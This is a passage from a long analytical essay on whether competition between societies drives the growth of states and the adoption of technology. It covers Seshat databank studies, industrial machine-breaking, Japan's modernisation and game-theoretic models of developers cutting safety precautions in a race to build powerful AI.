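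However, the researchers took the military technology's starting place from history, and societies near the steppe may also have had other advantages, such as early farming or access to trade routes. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, addressed part of this problem by statistically analysing where large societies arose in Africa and Eurasia. Both factors in the title helped predict this, so closeness to the steppe was not simply a proxy for a longer history of farming. The same four researchers carried out the simulation and the later analysis, so the analysis is not an independent check on the simulation.

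Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, built a more detailed simulation, which covers farming states of more than 200,000 square kilometres and the nomadic confederations of the steppe over the same three thousand years. States in his model expand, conquer one another and occasionally collapse. To match the historical record, he had to add several advances in military and agricultural efficiency at particular times in particular regions. He calls these advances contingent, meaning that they could have happened elsewhere, at other times or on another scale. Competition may thus explain why large states spread, but not which regions had them first.

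### Testing war against other explanations

A simulation can show that war was enough to produce a pattern, but other causes might have produced it too. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues therefore tested war against other possible causes in 2022. They used Seshat, a databank in which researchers record features of past societies century by century. Its sample covers 35 areas in ten world regions. In each region, the designers picked at least one area where complex societies emerged early, one where they emerged late and one in between, to get as much variety as possible. The data describe 373 societies between 9600 BC and AD 1900.

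The study measured social complexity in three ways. Scale combined a society's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. Hierarchy was the average number of levels in a society's administration, army and settlements. Government combined 11 signs of specialised administration. The researchers then looked for the best predictors of each measure among 17 candidates.

| Explanation | What the researchers measured | Result |
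|---|---|---|
| Farming | Crop yields; years since farming began | Predicts all three measures of complexity |
| War between societies | Variety and sophistication of military technology; spread of iron and cavalry | Predicts all three, with iron and cavalry the strongest |
| Services, trade and the demands of size | Public works, irrigation, markets, money, record-keeping, largest settlement, population, territory | No consistent effect |
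| Conflict within societies | Social classes, levels of hierarchy, grain as the main crop, human sacrifice | No consistent effect |
| Religion | Belief in supernatural punishment for immoral acts | No consistent effect |

Each candidate can be in or out of a model, so there are 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible combinations. The researchers tried them all and scored each on how accurately it predicted, with a penalty for extra variables. In a search this large, some variables will look useful by chance, and a few others did appear in the best models. Their effects were weak, and several were the opposite of what the theory behind them predicted.

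Whether a society's main crop was a cereal or a root did not help predict how complex it became once the model included the other variables. This counts against grain as a general cause of larger and more complex states, and so bears on Scott's argument that early states depended on cereals because officials could easily tax them. Rulers could still have forced people to grow grain.

### What the statistics show about cause

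In a simplified form, with a single candidate cause, the method fits this equation:

Xₜ₊₁ = a + bXₜ + cYₜ + error.

X is a measure of complexity, Y is the candidate cause, and t counts centuries. The term bXₜ accounts for the tendency of large societies to stay large. If c is reliably different from zero, Y in one century helps predict complexity in the next, beyond what past complexity predicts. Statisticians call this Granger causality. It is better evidence than a simple correlation between war and large states, which would also appear if large states caused war. Swapping X and Y in the equation tests whether X helps predict later values of Y, so the method allows for causation in both directions.

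But better weapons could help to predict the growth of states without causing it. If something the databank leaves out first improved weapons and then enlarged states, the method could wrongly identify the weapons as the cause. Using steps of a century also hides the order of changes within a century. For example, a ruler might centralise the government in one decade and equip a better army in the next.

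Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that causality is a difficult problem and call the kind they mean "evolutionary causality". They distinguish their approach from causal diagrams, which researchers use to state their assumptions about what affects what and work out what an intervention would change. The study therefore supports the claim that advances in warfare tended to come before growth in complexity, in a way that other listed factors did not, but it doesn't estimate how large Eurasian states would have become without mounted warfare.

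The databank cannot record the intensity of war directly in most centuries, so the study's military variable is the range of weapons, armour and fortifications, on the reasoning that people pay for expensive defences when their neighbours threaten them. This variable correlates at above 0.9 with a separate measure of the severity of war. But a rich state can afford more kinds of weapons than a poor one, so the variable may partly measure complexity.

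*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of the same databank, offers a partial reply. It found that world population, connections between regions, and key inventions such as iron metallurgy and horse riding predicted advances in military technology, while the size and government of the individual state had no major effect. That makes it less likely that military technology appears to explain large states only because large states produced it. Iron and cavalry spread so closely together that their effects are hard to separate, which is why the 2022 study treats them as one variable. Iron tools also improved harvests, so part of the effect that the study attributes to war may come from farming.

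### A retraction and the problem of missing evidence

Seshat, a databank about the distant past, has many gaps, and a dispute over religion showed how much findings can depend on how researchers fill them. Some researchers had argued that belief in gods or other supernatural forces that punish immoral behaviour made large societies possible by encouraging strangers to cooperate. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, published in Nature in 2019 by Harvey Whitehouse, Pieter François and colleagues, used Seshat to compare 414 societies from 30 regions and concluded that these beliefs usually appeared after societies had already become large.

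Bret Beheim, Quentin Atkinson and colleagues found that this conclusion held only if missing values were counted as evidence that people did not believe in moralizing gods, as the original analysis had done. The databank had no information about such gods for well over half of the observations. Whitehouse and his co-authors retracted the paper in 2021.

The error matters because the gaps were not random. Evidence of what people believed comes largely from writing, which appears mostly in societies that are already large. Suppose that half of all societies had always believed in moralizing gods, whatever their size, but researchers could detect the belief only in societies with writing. If they recorded every unknown case as an absence, belief would seem to jump from zero to 50% when writing appeared. Complexity would then seem to have produced the belief, even though religion had not changed.

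Many of the same researchers returned to the question in *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2022). Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that war between groups, supported by the available resources, had contributed to both social complexity and moralizing religion. On this account, the two occur together because they share causes, not because either produced the other.

The retraction doesn't refute the 2022 study of complexity. The disputed values concerned religion, and weapons and fortifications leave better physical traces than beliefs. The later study also used multiple imputation, in which a computer fills each gap with several plausible values based on the existing evidence, repeats the analysis with each set and combines the results. The conclusion therefore reflects uncertainty about the missing data. But the method can still mislead if undocumented societies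 differed from documented ones in ways that the surviving evidence doesn't reveal. The finding that religion had no consistent effect is especially vulnerable to this problem because the evidence on religion is the thinnest.

Independent data would help, but few studies have any. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of the mathematical study of history, lists eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, and six of them draw on the Seshat databank. A consistent mistake in Seshat could therefore affect most of the quantitative evidence.

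Historical records also overrepresent winners. A victorious empire leaves inscriptions, tax lists and monuments, while a small society that did well without a state may leave only a few post-holes. Researchers who studied only famous empires would find that war and conquest went together with success, because their sample would omit the warlike societies that failed. Seshat reduces this bias by covering the same areas through time, including places where complex societies came late, but it cannot include societies that left no evidence.

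*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies often shrank or became simpler, sometimes through several cycles of expansion and collapse, but that increases in complexity appear to have been more common than decreases. The existence of very large societies is not enough to show a pressure towards size, because no society can be smaller than a handful of people, and purely random change would therefore eventually produce some very large ones. More increases than decreases is what one would expect if there were such a pressure, but this pattern does not show that the pressure came from war. Archaeologists may also miss more of the decreases, since a shrinking society leaves less behind.

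### Rulers who designed their institutions

Many rulers and advisers have redesigned governments on purpose, although Dafoe's theory and the simulations give planning a small role. Smaller societies have also deliberated about what to do. In *Emergency Decisions, Cultural-Selection Mechanics, and Group Selection*, Boehm (1996) examined detailed accounts of three tribal peoples debating how to respond to emergencies, and argued that researchers should study such decisions directly as part of how cultures change. If people can see a threat, discuss it and agree on a new institution, blind selection may explain little of the change.

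One reply is that competition selects among the designs that planners produce. People with good reasons for their designs still disagree about what will work, and many designs fail. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* fits this reply, since it describes societies that shrank because they never found institutions suited to governing a larger area or to a change in their surroundings. But where planners often succeed, practices can spread much faster than the New Guinea figures imply, and leaders' decisions explain more of when they spread.

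Competition can also take effect through planning. From 356 BC the minister Shang Yang reorganised Qin, another of the warring Chinese states, so that it could raise more grain and more soldiers. He tied rank to success in battle, registered households and weakened the hereditary nobility. When his patron died in 338 BC, the new ruler had Shang Yang killed but kept the main reforms. The change of ruler is a small natural test of whether the outcome depended on the person in charge. The new ruler had strong personal reasons to undo the reforms, but he still needed the army they gave him. Qin conquered its last major rival in 221 BC.

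We can't tell from a single case how often this happened, and the new ruler may have liked the power that the reforms gave him. If so, it is less clear that almost no one would have chosen a world of large states. None of the statistical studies measures what people wanted. Peasants who paid taxes and fought in the ruler's wars may well have preferred to live without him, as Scott argues many did when they stayed beyond the reach of early states. But successful rulers wanted large states and fought to create them. Each would have chosen a different winner, but many might have accepted the kind of world that resulted. If only the wishes of the most powerful count, as in the longer version of Assadi's definition, war could have driven the growth of states without producing an evolutionary future in his sense.

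## Industrial machinery and the rulers who had blocked it

For centuries, European governments often protected craftsmen from machines that could do the same work with fewer people. In 1551, the English Parliament banned gig mills, which raised the nap on woollen cloth. By the early nineteenth century, Parliament was repealing such laws and the army was guarding machinery. Wars between states had long rewarded rulers who could raise more money and soldiers, so it is puzzling that they blocked machines that would have made their countries richer, and that they stopped when they did.

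In an interview, Aviva Investors' *The Technology Trap* (2019), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey says the title of his book *The Technology Trap* refers to the long period before the Industrial Revolution when ruling classes frequently blocked new technology. Craft guilds, which controlled who could practise a trade, had strong political influence and resisted anything that threatened their members' jobs. Monarchs usually sided with the guilds, because craftsmen who lost their living might riot. Britain's government was the first to side with manufacturers and inventors instead.

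On Frey's account, rulers stopped blocking industrial machinery partly because they came to see falling behind foreign rivals as more dangerous than unrest at home. An online book review notes that he also stresses the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the crown. The review adds that, apart from the steam engine, most of the key inventions of the early Industrial Revolution would have been technically possible a century or two earlier. If so, inventors had been held back mainly by a lack of permission.

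Foreign competition cannot explain the change by itself, because European states had been fighting one another for centuries before any of them protected machines. Even extreme danger did not always persuade a ruler to accept them. Francis I of Austria was at war with France for much of 1792 to 1815 and lost badly to Napoleon. Yet according to Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail* (2012), he banned new factories in Vienna in 1802 and kept out imported machinery until 1811. He feared that factories would bring poor workers into the capital, where they might start a revolution.

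### Machine-breaking in Britain

The best-known story of a royal refusal rests on poor evidence. Elizabeth I supposedly denied the clergyman William Lee a patent for the stocking frame, a knitting machine he invented in 1589, because it would ruin her subjects who knitted by hand, and Lee took it to France. Conversable Economist's *The Story of William Lee and His Knitting Machine* (2019) traces the story to a history that Gravenor Henson wrote more than two centuries later. Henson also discusses the excessive monopolies of Elizabeth's time, which suggests another possible motive for the refusal, since a patent was itself a monopoly.

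Even if the story is true, refusing a patent is much weaker than banning a machine. Anyone could still build a stocking frame, and by about 1750 England had some 14,000 of them.

The Luddites, who broke machines in the Midlands and the north of England from 1811, included many framework knitters whose trade had depended on the stocking frame for generations. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap, poor-quality stockings and who hired people without an apprenticeship. An article from History Cooperative argues that machine-breakers wrecked some machines and spared others to keep control over their work and influence which technical methods were adopted, so they did not necessarily oppose all innovation. Frey thinks their opposition made sense. He told Aviva Investors that factories replaced middle-income craftsmen with children, and that cheaper cloth did not come close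 to making up for the craftsmen's lost income.

The government had opportunities to take the workers' side. Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, had asked Parliament to enforce the old laws against machinery, but Parliament repealed them in 1809. In 1812 it made destroying stocking frames a capital crime, as Atlas Obscura recounts. The historian Eric Hobsbawm pointed out in *The Machine Breakers* (1952) that the government used more soldiers against the Luddites than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808.

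Some officials cited foreign rivals as a reason for protecting machines. After riots in Lancashire in 1779, magistrates at Preston resolved that destroying cotton machinery would only transfer it to other countries and damage British trade. The resolution was public and suited the mill owners, so concern about rivals may not have been the magistrates' main motive. Parliament also restricted the export of textile machinery until 1843, which reduced British machine-makers' sales. That law is better evidence of concern about rivals, but it also helped mill owners, whose interests are hard to separate from the state's.

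### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm machinery is a better test of whether rulers were right to fear unrest. Threshing grain by hand, to separate it from its husks, provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In 1830, labourers began destroying these machines and burning farm property in protests named after an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

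Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, examined 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. They located threshing machines using official agricultural surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared the locations with records of more than 3,000 incidents of unrest between 1830 and 1832. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of those without one.

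This comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines. The two economists therefore used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil because heavy clay held water and was hard to work, so soil affected where farmers bought machines. Soil was not correlated with riots before 1830, spending on the poor or the share of people who worked in agriculture, so it probably had little effect on the riots except through the machines.

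After adjusting for other differences, parishes with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with no heavy soil. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 6.4 riots per recorded machine. The figure is so large partly because most machines were missing from the sources. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in advertisements. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the estimate would fall to roughly 0.7 riots per actual machine.

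The effect also depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, on which labourers had often kept animals. Caprettini and Voth regard these results as only suggestive, because the soil method does not work well in smaller samples.

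Rulers who blocked machines to keep the peace therefore had good reason to expect unrest. The British state accepted the unrest and sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Some local magistrates disagreed and advised farmers to give up their machines, until the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told them that threshing machines deserved the same legal protection as any other property. Foreign competition played little part in the dispute, since the Corn Laws largely shielded British farmers from imported grain.

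The labourers' riots did not stop mechanisation, but they may have delayed it. In the abstract of an earlier discussion paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth report that technology adoption and patent numbers lagged for decades in the affected areas. This finding calls for some caution because the published article omits it.

### Rivalry between states and the speed of adoption

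Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested whether competition between states speeds up the adoption of technology in general. Their model resembles Frey's account. A government receives support from firms that want to block a new technology and from consumers who want it. It may also come into conflict with another state, and better technology improves its chances. It chooses the level of support for technology, s, that maximises

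3V(s; τ) + f(s) + c(s).

V is the expected result of conflict, while f and c are the technology's direct effects on firms and consumers. V counts three times because a defeat hurts the government, firms and consumers. The competitiveness of the international system, τ, is the chance of a disagreement divided by the spread of states' capabilities, so it is higher when states are more evenly matched. As τ rises, technology becomes more valuable for defence and the government supports it more.

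A simpler version with invented numbers shows how a government might change its mind. Suppose a machine would hurt its opponents by 10 more than it would benefit its supporters. Defeat in a conflict would hurt each of the three parties by 100, and having the machine lowers the chance of defeat by 20 percentage points. The machine therefore reduces their combined expected loss in a conflict by 60. The government will block the machine if the chance of a conflict is below one in six and permit it if the chance is higher, even though the machine's opponents at home are just as strong as before.

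To test the theory, Milner and Solstad used data on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. For each country and technology, they calculated the yearly growth in use per person. They stopped counting a technology once its leading user began to abandon it, so that replacing the telegraph with the telephone would not count as a failure to adopt technology.

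They measured competition by how unevenly states shared six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. If πᵢ is the share of one state and n is the number of states,

concentration = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

The result is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. Four states with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give a value of about 0.26. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, the value is 0.6. The researchers treat low concentration as a sign of strong competition, and they found more wars, military disputes and military spending when concentration was low.

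Technology also spread faster at those times. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, expected growth in use rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. At the higher rate, use per person doubles in about 12 years instead of 16. The study found smaller effects for comparable changes in democracy, civil war or war between states.

The result held for major and minor powers, inside and outside Europe, and in the twentieth century alone. It also held when the researchers removed groups of technologies, adjusted for the pace of invention or left out each country's own resources when measuring concentration. When they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, the effect became about 20% stronger, as the theory predicts.

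However, the study's 82,567 observations are not independent tests of the effect of concentration, because every country has the same concentration value in a given year. Milner and Solstad also ran the analysis on worldwide averages, which left 188 yearly observations, and again found a clear relationship. But concentration changes slowly, so the years are not independent either. Adding the average level of democracy to this analysis reduced the estimated effect by more than a third, so part of the apparent effect of competition may come from political change.

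Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since states need technology to produce steel and use energy. The researchers got similar results when they left out those two resources. They found that changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that this order does not prove causation and that the two probably influence each other in the long run. The data also begin after Britain had started to protect its machines, so they provide no test of Frey's explanation of that change.

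Sweden's railways provide more direct evidence of what politicians were thinking. For more than 25 years, the Swedish parliament had rejected proposals for state funding, and attempts to raise private money had failed. Opponents argued, among other things, that railways would spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, shortly before parliament met, and the state soon agreed to build the main lines. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications in a speech to parliament. By the early 1870s, the state was spending almost 15% of its revenue on railways.

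The politicians already knew that railways could carry troops, but the war made this seem more urgent. The case, however, supports a general link between threats and adoption better than it supports the study's measure. Concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, which the main estimate associates with less than half a percentage point of extra growth a year. A war involving Russia, Sweden's large neighbour, probably mattered more than the worldwide distribution of resources.

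### Firearms and industry in Japan

Japan restricted one foreign technology during a long peace and later adopted many others under threat. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a period of civil war. Japanese smiths learned to make them, and within a few decades rival lords were using thousands in battle. The Tokugawa family won the wars, and its shoguns, or military rulers, governed from 1603 until the 1860s. They licensed gunmakers and restricted who could own guns.

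In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin presented this as a deliberate return to the sword and as proof that a society can abandon a weapon. Later historians have questioned how much Japan gave up. David Howell argues in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. The slowdown in gun development is clearer, since most Japanese guns in the early nineteenth century were still matchlocks, which European armies had replaced long before.

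The shoguns could restrict guns because they had removed the competition that made guns necessary. No Japanese lord could expect to gain by starting an arms race, and no foreign power seriously threatened to invade. Japan had local versions of two conditions that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future on a world scale: a government over all the competitors and a strong advantage for defenders. The ocean provided much of the defensive advantage, but it protected Japan less once foreign navies had steamships.

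In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States sailed four warships toward Edo (now Tokyo) and demanded that Japan open its ports. He returned the next year with a larger fleet and obtained a treaty. Japanese officials knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War a decade earlier. Further treaties in 1858 limited Japan's control over its tariffs and exempted many foreigners from its courts.

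The pressure to adopt foreign weapons was strong enough to continue through a change of government. The shogunate ended its ban on large ships in 1853, opened a naval school with Dutch instructors and began building a shipyard with French help. Many of its opponents wanted to expel foreigners. After British ships bombarded Kagoshima in 1863 and a Western fleet defeated the Chōshū domain in 1864, the two most powerful opposing domains bought Western weapons instead. They led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868, and the new Meiji government extended the modernisation the shogunate had started.

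The Meiji leaders knew what they were choosing. Between 1871 and 1873, several of the most senior, including Iwakura Tomomi and Ōkubo Toshimichi, travelled through the United States and Europe to study factories, schools, armies and governments. Their official slogan was "rich country, strong army". In a memorandum of 1874, Ōkubo argued that a country's strength depends on its people's wealth, which depends on how much they produce, so the government should promote industry. The government built railways and model factories, introduced conscription, and abolished both the lords' domains and the hereditary stipends of the samurai, the warrior class.

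Japan's leaders had little freedom to reject modern weapons or the taxes and industries needed to pay for them, but they could decide much else. They disagreed in 1873 about whether to invade Korea, and in 1881 about whether to adopt a British-style parliament or a constitution closer to Prussia's. Full industrialisation was also not the only way to stay independent. Siam, now Thailand, industrialised far less than Japan and lost territory, but it kept its independence partly because Britain and France found it useful to have a state between their colonies.

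A small group of leaders with power over the whole country chose to industrialize Japan, often against armed resistance from samurai and riots by farmers. But they did not choose the international conditions they faced, in which a country without steamships and modern guns had to accept another country's terms. Military competition limited the kinds of state that could last, as Dafoe's theory predicts, but it did not determine the contents of Japan's constitution.

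### Ideas, power and the choice of machines

Competition can make governments adopt machines only if someone has invented them. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that industrialisation depended on educated Europeans coming to believe that people could improve their lives by studying nature and sharing what they learned. He had also argued, in *The Enlightened Economy* (2009), that Britain had many skilled mechanics who could turn such knowledge into working machines. On this view, rivalry alone would not have produced an industrial revolution, and much of its timing depended on ideas.

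Mokyr's account also gives competition a role. Because Europe was politically divided, thinkers whose own rulers persecuted them could often move elsewhere. Milner and Solstad draw on his argument that international rivalry can overcome groups that block technology at home. Mokyr's theory of ideas and skills helps explain why the machines became available when they did, and Frey's theory of rivalry helps explain why so many governments later wanted them.

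Neither account shows who benefited. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people with power choose how technology develops, including whether machines replace workers or make them more useful. They stress that higher output per worker does not guarantee higher wages. If two people with a threshing machine can do the work of ten, average output per worker rises fivefold, but a farmer with the same amount of grain no longer needs the other eight. Wages tend to rise when machines create new tasks, or when workers have enough power to demand a share of the gains.

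British workers waited a long time for that share. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Technology Trap*, Frey writes that many ordinary people would have been "better off had the industrial world never arrived". Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later improvement partly to railways and other industries that created new kinds of work, and partly to trade unions and political reform. If they are right, Britain could have industrialized and still spread the gains sooner, with different laws and a different distribution of power.

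Japan's silk industry mechanised in more than one way. The government opened a model mill at Tomioka in 1872 with expensive French equipment, but the mill struggled to make a profit. Private owners in the Suwa district built cheaper machines, largely from wood, and used them to produce silk for the same export markets. Both kinds of mill relied heavily on young women, whose wages and hours depended on employers and the law as well as on the machines.

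Competition can still restrict these choices. A mill owner who pays more or runs shorter hours than his rivals may lose business, the same problem the hockey players faced. A rule for the whole industry removes that problem among domestic firms, but they still have to compete with foreign ones. When Parliament considered limiting factory hours, opponents warned that foreign manufacturers would take Britain's trade. Parliament still passed a law in 1847 that limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day, and British cotton exports continued to grow.

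## A mathematical model of a race to build AI

In the history of industrial machinery, the effect of rivalry is hard to separate from the effects of mill owners' pursuit of profit and rulers' fear of riots. A mathematical model avoids this difficulty because researchers can state exactly what each competitor wants and work out what competition alone would lead it to do. The results apply only to competitors who resemble the ones in the model.

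Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They assume, without argument, that the first such AI will transform the world and that a team that neglects safety may cause a disaster. Later researchers have changed many of the model's other assumptions, which alters some of its best-known results.

### The rules of the race

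Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's own level of safety, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it, where e is the enmity between the teams. If the enmity is 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

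A team without rivals would choose complete safety, since it would lose nothing by being slow. So all the danger in the model comes from competition. The three researchers work out how great the danger is by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

### Two teams that know each other's capability

Let the stronger team, the leader, be ahead in capability by Δ and choose safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect a payoff of (1 − e)s. To win instead, the follower has to make up the difference in capability by taking fewer precautions, so its own safety must be slightly below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then also slightly below s − Δ. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

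s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

So the leader cannot keep its safety above Δ/e, the lead divided by the enmity. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is at most 0.4, and the chance of disaster is at least 60%. At a safety level of 0.4, the leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. Both teams would be better off if they both took every precaution. The leader would still win, because both would slow down equally, and the payoffs would rise to 1 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower.

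Armstrong and his co-authors describe how a series of small safety cuts could lead teams away from this better result. Both teams begin with complete safety. The follower cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and moves ahead, the leader makes a small cut to get back in front, and the cycle repeats. Each cut benefits the team that makes it at the time. The process stops when the leader reaches 0.4 and the follower 0.2, because another cut would let the follower win with less than a 20% chance of success, and it can already expect 0.2 by losing. The follower's recklessness never causes a disaster here, since the leader builds the AI, but it prevents the leader from slowing down.

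Lower levels of safety can also be stable. If the follower took no precautions at all, the leader could stay ahead only with a safety level of 0.2 or less. Armstrong and colleagues use the highest stable level, so their results for this version of the race are the most favourable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives a reason to prefer that level. In its version of the race, luck also affects who wins, and there is only one equilibrium. As luck becomes less important, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e and both teams' payoffs approach the values above.

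### More teams, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, which they vary to compare different races. When μ is high, differences in capability usually matter more than the speed a team can gain by skipping precautions. When μ is close to zero, capability hardly matters and teams take almost no precautions.

The equilibrium also depends on what the n teams know. If no team knows even its own capability, each chooses

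s = μ/(en).

Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth es, so the gain is εes/μ. But the cut also adds to the danger in the one case in n in which the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). If every team knows every capability, the winner chooses its lead over the second team divided by e, as before. In all three cases, safety cannot exceed 1. The paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster when μ = 2:

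| Number of teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Greater enmity never makes the race safer. Additional teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large race is seldom weak. With μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

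More information can make disaster more likely, which surprised the researchers. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, the stronger team chooses 0.95, because a team that capable is probably well ahead. If both know both capabilities, the small lead lets the stronger team choose a safety of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 5% to 90%. Information has the opposite effect when the teams are far apart. With capabilities of 1 and 0, the stronger team chooses 0.5 if it knows only its own capability, but complete safety if it knows both.

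Which effect is larger on average depends on how often each situation arises. When teams know only their own capability, a dangerous winner appears only if every team is weak, which becomes very rare as μ grows. When they know everything, a dangerous winner appears whenever the top two teams are close in capability, however strong they are. But full information can be safer than knowing only one's own capability when enmity and μ are both low. With two teams and enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if teams know everything, 78% if they know only their own capability, and 50% if they know nothing.

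### Adding luck

In the original model, the slightest advantage in score guarantees victory. Real research depends partly on luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give a team with score kᵢ a chance of beating a rival with score kⱼ equal to

1 / (1 + exp[−m(kᵢ − kⱼ)]).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 0, each team has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning when m is 6 and more than 99% when m is 50. Armstrong's model corresponds to an infinite m.

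More luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting precautions does less to help a team win. Luck also affects whether information makes the race more dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, the race is more dangerous when teams know both capabilities than when each knows only its own if m is above about 6, but safer if m is lower. The claim that teams should keep their capabilities secret therefore depends on how closely research progress determines the winner.

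The three researchers also consider races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. The more the danger depends on the loser, the less safety the teams choose, because part of the benefit of a team's precautions comes when it loses, and a rival's safe victory is worth less to it than its own. In one example, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both contribute equally to overall safety, and the enmity is 0.5. Their safety is then a quarter lower than when only the winner's precautions matter, unless safety was already complete in that case.

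Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical races. In 1957, the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 of these missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. The case shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that m is hard to measure, so such cases do not test the model's numerical predictions.

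### Races that last

In Armstrong's model, teams choose their level of safety once, and then the race ends. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, instead divides the race into rounds. In each round, a team either follows safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignores them. Teams earn income from AI products during the race, shared in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish also wins a prize. A team that ignores safety risks a setback, but only to itself. Han and colleagues used the same rules in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020).

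In a simplified calculation, the length of the race affects whether ignoring safety is profitable. Suppose ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, precautions cost nothing, and the rival team is careful. In a short race, nearly all the money comes from the prize. A team that ignores safety wins the whole prize instead of half, so doing so is more profitable if the chance of losing everything is below 50%. In a long race, teams earn most of the money along the way. Extra speed raises the team's share of that income only from 50% to 60%, so ignoring safety is more profitable only if the risk is below about 17%. Believing that powerful AI is close can therefore encourage recklessness even if nothing else has changed.

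*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a competition in which the competitors can wait. Two states gradually learn about a technology. At each stage, a state can hold back, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. Using the most powerful version makes the state more likely to win but also makes a disaster more likely.

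Making the powerful version safer can then increase the overall danger. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3 and one state ahead, neither state uses its most powerful version before mastering it if each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, both always use it. An improvement from 21% to 16% would lead both states to take a risk they had been avoiding. Further improvements would reduce the danger, since both states would already be using the powerful version all the time. Sharing a safety technique with a rival may backfire if it makes a technology safe enough that states choose to use it while the risk is still serious.

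Stafford and colleagues also find that a large lead does not always make a race safer, although it does in Armstrong's two-team case. If enmity is high and the team behind still has a chance of winning, it may gamble, and the danger falls if that team catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants also tended to take more risks when they were behind.

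### Races without a single winner

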